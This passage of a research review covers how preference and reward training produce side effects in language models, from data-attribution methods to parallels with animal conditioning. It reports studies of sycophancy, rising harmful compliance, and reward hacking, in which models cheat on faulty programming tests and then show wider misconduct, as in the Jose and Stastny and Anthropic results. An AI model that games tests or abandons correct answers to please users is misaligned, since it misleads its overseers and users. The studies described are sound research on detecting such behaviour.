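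The ranking's advantage over simpler methods is less certain. Removing random sets of 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs gave harmful-reply rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, which suggests that retraining alone can shift the result by about a percentage point. A language model was also used to rank pairs by how toxic the accepted response was compared with the rejected one. Removing the top 30,000 pairs in that ranking reduced harmful replies to 3.61%, not much worse than 2.86%. With only 3,000 pairs removed, the language model's ranking worked better.

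Ranking all the pairs by activations cost about $30, compared with $500 using the language model. But the $30 doesn't include finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 replies from each version to each of 8,000 requests, both with and without formatting instructions, for a total of 3.2 million replies.

This ranking also requires someone to have already noticed the behaviour. To look for unknown changes, the researchers took random samples of real user prompts and training pairs, and calculated the similarity between every behaviour vector and every pair vector. A clustering algorithm grouped similar prompts together and similar pairs together, and a person read the groups to work out what had changed.

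In OLMo 2, the groups suggested more bold text, longer replies to greetings and more compliance with harmful requests. Direct counts confirmed the first two. Bold markers rose from about 1.1 to 6.1 per reply, and replies to greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. In OLMo 3, a group of role-play prompts led the researchers to find that harmful replies had risen from 39.3% to 70.0%.

Clustering can easily miss rare changes. If a change affects one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 350 prompts has about a 3% chance of including an example. It is also unclear whether clustering could have found the weakness to formatting instructions. The paper credits the method with the discovery, but Goodfire says the researchers first noticed it in real user prompts, and doesn't claim that clustering alone would find it again. The role-play result is therefore better evidence that the method can reveal a harmful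 change nobody was looking for.

### When no particular examples are to blame

Removing training pairs works only if a limited number of them cause the behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a behaviour that didn't come from a limited number of pairs. They asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong or questioned its answer. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Removing the 60,000 pairs that ranked highest under Xiao and Aranguri's method didn't reduce the rate after training.

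Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs included a factual correction from the user, and none showed the model abandoning a right answer. When just one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the accepted response only 10.6% of the time, so someone inspecting these preferences would have expected sycophancy to fall.

The cause seems to be a difference between the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the accepted response and a small one wrote the rejected response. The large model abandoned right answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on such pairs favours whatever distinguishes the large model's writing from the small one's, and apparently also strengthens the large model's other tendencies in the trained model. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with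 15 combinations of source models. The trained model's sycophancy rose with ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the source models of the accepted and rejected responses abandoned right answers. This log ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy.

Reversing the labels gave even stronger evidence. The model gave in 35% of the time after training with the large model's responses accepted, but only 0.6% of the time after training with the small model's accepted. The text was the same in both cases, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

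About 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect, so randomly removing more than 70% of the dataset would not weaken it. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing source models that are about equally sycophantic. Such matching would help only with traits that developers have thought to measure in those models.

### Reading the preferences before training

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe what a preference dataset favours without choosing the features in advance. They convert both responses in each pair into vectors that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder breaks these differences down into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong, and the researchers test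 the description on up to 300 others. They then estimate each feature's effect on people's choices:

P(A wins) = σ(c + β · z + γ · ℓ)

z measures how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The fitted numbers are c, β and γ, and σ converts the total into a probability. Including ℓ stops a feature from looking popular merely because it accompanies longer answers.

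On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points. In another dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, apparently because the subject was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on that dataset might also penalise sustainability in answers where it is relevant.

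Many of the LMArena votes against refusals favoured harmful answers. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest, a small reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its overall performance didn't suffer. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

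The 32 features gave about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so they missed much of what a reward model can learn. A habit as rare as mentioning goblins probably wouldn't get its own feature. The method also can't reveal every bias in a reward model, because some come from the base model rather than the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models had different value biases, even when the source and amount of preference data were the same.

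Other researchers therefore examine the reward model itself. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and filtered them with counterfactual tests. This identified six suspected weaknesses, including high scores for padding and prestigious-sounding language. A sample this small is likely to reveal only common weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. They also found new biases, some towards particular models' styles and others related to the order of answers.

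### Does a bias in the reward reach the model?

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward that people can read. They divided Anthropic's principles for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on these criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers chose the weights to match a language model's rankings of responses.

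When the researchers used rankings by Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although Anthropic's principles discourage sycophancy. This could have gone unnoticed in an ordinary reward model, but here they could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. After training with the penalty, models were much less likely to change their rating of a text when the user claimed to like or dislike it. They were also less likely to do this when rating arguments, although the training had used only poems and maths solutions.

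Gaebler and colleagues then tested whether a bias in preference labels could pass into a model. They altered the labels to favour recommending jobs that matched gender stereotypes more often. With ordinary reward models, stronger bias in the labels led the trained models to recommend more stereotypical jobs. The models also recommended more stereotypical films, although their training covered only jobs. The recommendations hardly changed with the readable reward, whose criteria could penalise treating men and women differently but couldn't directly favour the stereotype.

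This is strong evidence that a bias in an ordinary reward model can reach a trained model and spread to a task that training never rewarded. But the researchers trained the models to imitate the best response from a fixed set. In reinforcement learning, a model keeps producing new responses, so it has more opportunity to exploit gaps in the criteria. A readable reward also shows only the behaviours its designers listed, so it would have no visible weight on creature words unless someone had thought to include them.

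### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they need and in how much a developer must already suspect.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Must someone name the behaviour first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | The model's replies | Writing, answering and scoring tens of thousands of prompts | Yes, as a broad type of failure |
| TURF | A failing reply and the training data | Describing every training example | Yes |
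| Ranking pairs by activations | The earlier version's weights, both versions' replies and the preference pairs | Finding prompts that trigger the behaviour, and retraining to confirm the cause | Yes |
| Clustering activations | As for ranking | A person's time to interpret the groups | No |
| Describing preferences | The preference pairs | Training a small autoencoder and describing 32 features | No |
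| Readable reward | Control over the reward | Scoring every response on dozens of criteria | Yes, in the list of criteria |

A developer with full access could describe the preferences before training and cluster the activations afterwards, since neither method requires knowing which behaviour to look for. Any behaviour found this way needs the same controls as one noticed by accident. Its frequency also needs to be measured on new replies, because the examples selected by a search will make the behaviour look more common than it is. If a model fails 5% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and the search samples ten replies to each, about 12 prompts will produce at least three failures by chance.

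## Where does the comparison with animal learning hold, and where does it fail?

Developers could search for side effects more efficiently if they knew which ones to expect. Experiments on animals were enough to predict what else would change in the behaviour of a rat that earns food by pressing one of seven levers. Whether they can also help predict side effects in language models depends on how similarly animals and models learn.

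Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives one reason to expect a close resemblance. Associationists hold that animals and people learn by gradually strengthening or weakening associations, in much the same way for every task. Rothschild argues that neural networks support a modest version of this view, because small corrections that reduce error now produce systems that write, play chess and generate images. A similar correction appears in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an influential account of how animals learn what predicts food:

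change in expectation = rate × (food received − total food expected)

The term r − b in reward training has the same form as the prediction error in animal learning. An animal that fully expects food learns nothing when the food arrives, and a model whose eight answers to a prompt are all correct learns nothing from that prompt.

Rothschild considers what follows about human learning if today's AI systems are good models of it, and the argument covers only how training changes a network. Rothschild accepts that these networks depend on structures that no associationist proposed, and that a trained model's handling of a prompt can look more like reasoning than conditioning. A shared learning rule therefore doesn't guarantee that training will have the same side effects in animals and networks.

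### Competition between responses

A rat that presses a lever more has less time to groom, and a model that gives one answer more often must give others less often. In both cases, behaviours share a fixed total. Herrnstein had to assume this total for the rat, but the model's total is fixed because the probabilities of its possible answers must sum to one.

Everything a rat does takes up part of the same hour, but a model's probabilities add up to one separately for each prompt. A change in its maths answers therefore doesn't reduce the room for anything in its advice about sleep. Features within a reply needn't compete either, since a hedge and a joke can both fit unless length is limited. Competition between behaviours therefore predicts fewer of a model's side effects than of a rat's.

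The comparison fails for behavioural contrast. When pecking at a red light stops producing food, a pigeon pecks more at a green light that still does. There is no similar reason to expect a model to respond more to one set of prompts when the reward for another set ends. If training instead penalised a response to one set, that response would tend to become rarer on similar prompts too, because the same weights produce both, and this is the opposite of contrast.

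### Spread to similar situations

Stimulus generalisation occurs when an animal gives a learned response in situations that resemble the original one, as when pigeons trained to peck at one colour also peck at others. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a forum post by a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years, describes how a response can generalise too little or too much. A dog that learns to sit during a class in the park may not sit at home, because it learned to respond to the park as well as the word. Another dog may sit at any spoken command. Trainers make a response more general by varying the place, the person and anything else that shouldn't matter. They make it more specific by rewarding it after the right cue and punishing it after the most similar wrong one.

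Both methods have counterparts in models, which makes this one of the strongest parts of the comparison. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, which covers seven experimental set-ups, reports that a fixed system prompt can act like the park, and that rewording the prompt can restore traits elsewhere, including unwanted ones. Khursheed and colleagues mostly confined a behaviour to one cue by penalising the behaviour when the cue was absent.

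Similarity between situations is harder to judge for language models than for animals, because sentences have no physical scale as colours do. Murray and colleagues found that changing a single word could reverse a model's answer. It is therefore better to measure similarity inside the model, as Zhao and colleagues did when they compared a model's activity under different system prompts.

### Credit for what came before the reward

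Food seems to strengthen a bird's last peck most and earlier pecks less. Reward training of a model also strengthens whatever accompanied success, but it usually doesn't give earlier behaviour less credit, so a hedge in the opening sentence gets as much credit as one beside the answer. Unintended changes in an animal should therefore appear mostly in what it did shortly before food, while those in a model should appear mostly at points where it could easily have written something else.

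Animal trainers reduce the problem of delayed reward by marking the right action with a click and giving the treat afterwards. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* suggests marking the point where a model's reasoning went wrong, then letting the model try again from just before it. The update rule supports this idea. Suppose two continuations of the same text score 1 and 0. With their average as the baseline, r − b is +½ for the first and −½ for the second. The words before the split receive both amounts, which cancel exactly, so the update credits or penalises only the words after it. This would prevent many accidental changes to earlier text, although a hedge in the better continuation would still get credit.

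### What the learner already tends to do

Hamsters learn to dig for food much more readily than they learn to wash themselves for it. In models, habits from pretraining play the same role as these natural tendencies. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code more often during reinforcement training, even when the rewards were random.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how a starting tendency can outweigh a difference in reward. Suppose a model gives answer A 30% of the time and answer B 5% of the time. A scores 0.8, B scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so the average score is 0.29. If each answer has its own logit, that logit rises in proportion to the answer's probability times its score above the average. The product is 0.153 for A and 0.036 for B, so A's logit rises over four times as fast even though B scores higher. *Mirage or Method?* similarly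 links several odd results of reward training, such as gains from inaccurate rewards, to how well the model already suits the task.

The comparison fails where food itself brings out a behaviour. Raccoons rubbed their coins together even though this delayed the food, and the habit grew stronger with training. A language model doesn't encounter its reward as the raccoons encountered food, because the score is normally used only to calculate changes to the weights. A habit that consistently lowers the model's score should become rarer with training.

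Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) also warns against thinking of the score as something a model wants. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A system rewarded for putting rubbish away gets better at recognising rubbish and picking it up, but need not care about the score. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* uses the example of a dog learning to stand on its hind legs. The trainer rewards it for lifting its front paws slightly because this helps it learn to stand, not because slightly raised paws are valuable.

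If Turner is right, the same rewarded behaviour can have different side effects, depending on which computation produced it. The experiment with Alice and Bob supports this, because an observer who saw only the rewarded answers could not have predicted the refusals under the other tag. Turner later conceded that language models have already learned about reward from their training text, so training could strengthen reasoning about the score if that reasoning helped to earn it.

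### When the reward stops

*Alignment Fine-Tuning* calls extinction, the decline of a learned response once its reward ends, one of the biggest problems in animal training. For example, a puppy that has learned not to jump up at people will start again in a home where nobody enforces the rule.

The neuroscientist originally assumed that language models keep updating their weights in response to individual users, and so could lose their training in the same way. After readers commented, the neuroscientist revised the whole post and moved the ideas that depended on this assumption to the end. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so its habits don't weaken when rewards stop. The model can adapt during a conversation, but a new conversation starts from the same weights.

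Even continued training needn't cause extinction. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an animal's expectation of food falls when the expected food doesn't arrive. Reward training instead compares a model's responses with one another. If they all score zero, the average update favours none of them, whichever baseline the developers use. The habit may drift by chance, but the updates don't consistently weaken it.

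If all responses score the same and the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy is the starting policy π₀, so hedging that had risen from 20% to 25% would tend to fall back to 20%. The penalty would cause this fall, even though it would look like extinction.

Extinction doesn't erase what an animal has learned. Bouton and King taught rats in one place that a tone signalled a shock, then played the tone without shocks in another place until the rats stopped reacting. The rats reacted again when they heard the tone in the original place. Models can behave similarly after corrective training. Anthropic's cheating models stopped misbehaving in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in some tests where they acted as agents. The important difference is that Anthropic had to train a better response, whereas Bouton and King only had to stop the shocks.

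### Hunger, time and exact copies

A hungry rat starts pressing more often without having learned anything new, and a well-fed one may stop. A language model has no clear equivalent of hunger or fullness, and it keeps giving the rewarded answers even when it has nothing left to learn from a prompt. Stress may matter too. Seligman and Maier's yoked dogs learned to escape less well than dogs that had never received shocks. They later proposed that passivity is the normal reaction to such shocks, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. The yoked models that Schulz trained have no stress response, and they showed little or no such deficit.

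Interresponse times are also hard to apply to a model, because they depend on the learner being able to let time pass without responding. When a model writes, each word follows the last, and computer delays don't affect what it learns. The number of words between two uses of "however" can replace the waiting time, and Anger's correction for opportunity still works. But some explanations of interresponse times in animals don't apply to models. A rat can groom while it waits, and the food may strengthen grooming as well. A model can fill the gap only with more words, which belong to the same scored response. The physical limits on how fast a pigeon can peck don't apply to words either.

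In other ways, models are better experimental subjects than animals, because researchers can copy a model exactly and read its weights before a test. Schulz used the weights to build a simplified version of each copy, which described its current answers and how a small change in the weights would alter them. Before the copies trained on the new task, Schulz used these versions to predict that the contingent copies would gain 3.08 to 5.39 points more than their twins, depending on the target sequence. The actual difference was 3.27 to 5.39 points. Swapping the twins' sensitivity to weight changes reversed the predicted advantage, while predictions based only on their starting answers showed almost no advantage. The earlier training had left a side effect that couldn't be seen in the copies' answers before the new training.

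### Can a model learn without reward?

Blodgett in the 1920s, and later Tolman, let rats explore a maze without food. When they added food, the rats' performance improved abruptly, so the rats must already have learned something about the layout. Tolman called this latent learning, and it challenged the idea that animals learn only through reward.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in language models in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. The models first answered maths problems without having their answers checked, and training treated every answer alike by setting to 1 the term that normally depends on r − b. The models then went through ordinary training, with rewards for right answers. The table shows average percentage accuracy over six maths tests.

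| Model | Before | After the unrewarded stage | Rewards only | Unrewarded stage, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved in the unrewarded stage, and all did slightly better with both stages than with rewards alone. Results were less consistent on tasks operating a computer or phone. In one test of finding items on a screen, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 62.2% to 71.8% without rewards, while a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 78.4% to 77.3%.

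Setting the term to 1 reinforces every answer the model gives. The equivalent for a rat would be getting food after every response, rather than running a maze without food. If every answer had scored zero, the model would have learned nothing from the scores.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the unrewarded stage lets a model organise what it knows without bias from rewards. A simpler explanation is that this stage makes the model more consistent. Reinforcing every answer equally has no average effect at first, but chance differences can compound until the model settles on answers it already gave often. If those answers are usually right, accuracy rises.

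The mathematical proof doesn't rule this out. It assumes that wherever the current policy has moved away from the reference policy, it has moved towards more useful words, which is close to assuming the conclusion. At the start of training, the two policies are identical, so the formula in the proof predicts no change.

The benefit of combining the stages is also uncertain. Each stage was set to 500 steps, so the models that went through both seem to have trained for twice as long. About four fifths of the largest benefit, 3.1 points for Qwen 1.5B, comes from three more right answers out of 30 on one test and two more out of 40 on another.

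A model's initial training, in which it learns from text without reward, may be a better counterpart to exploring the maze. Much of what the model learns then may not show in its behaviour until later training brings it out.

### Resemblance or character?

A model learns from text which traits tend to go together in people, and nothing in a pigeon's training corresponds to this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases the character account on the model's knowledge of these associations. In one of its examples, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

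An account based on animal learning and one based on characters make different predictions about which unrewarded behaviours will increase. Response induction should strengthen behaviour that resembles the rewarded response. If training selects a character, it should strengthen that character's other behaviours, including those that don't resemble the rewarded response.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested something close to this with reinforcement learning. They trained a Llama model on about 19,000 invented documents in which AI systems that cheat for reward prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. They then rewarded the model on programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Afterwards, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices much more often. Neither the documents alone nor the rewarded cheating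 alone had this effect. Cheating on a programming test hardly resembles moral reasoning, so the result favours the character account. The experiment also matches latent learning more closely than the one by Xiong and colleagues, because the model learned the link without reward and showed it only after reward training.

The accounts also differ on what should happen if the training prompt permits cheating. If the permission works only as a cue, like the park in dog training, an irrelevant sentence should limit the spread of misconduct equally well. On the character account, the meaning of the sentence matters, because cheating with permission is not a sign of dishonesty. Jose and Stastny found that models trained with permission cheated but scored about the same for misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. That fits the character account, but irrelevant sentences can also weaken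 traits, so part of the benefit may come from the permission acting as a cue. Comparing the permission with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how large that part is.

Another of their results fits poorly with the character account. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged. Cheating should then have been weaker evidence of a bad character, but reward training led to more misconduct with the documents than without them. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

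Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new link between traits more easily than override an old one, which the model learned from far more text. The documents may even have strengthened the old link. The experiment used only one model and one set of tasks, and the documents had already raised one measure of misconduct before reward training.

An associationist could accept that text links traits, since a model that learns to predict the next word is learning associations. The chain that Hahm and colleagues created, from the rubber-duck style to whisky, arguably fits this account better than the selection of a single character, because no document described a character with both traits. To test the two explanations, researchers could train a model on documents in which two traits always appear together but belong to different people. Strengthening one trait should then bring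 out the other if the model learns simple associations, but not if it selects characters.
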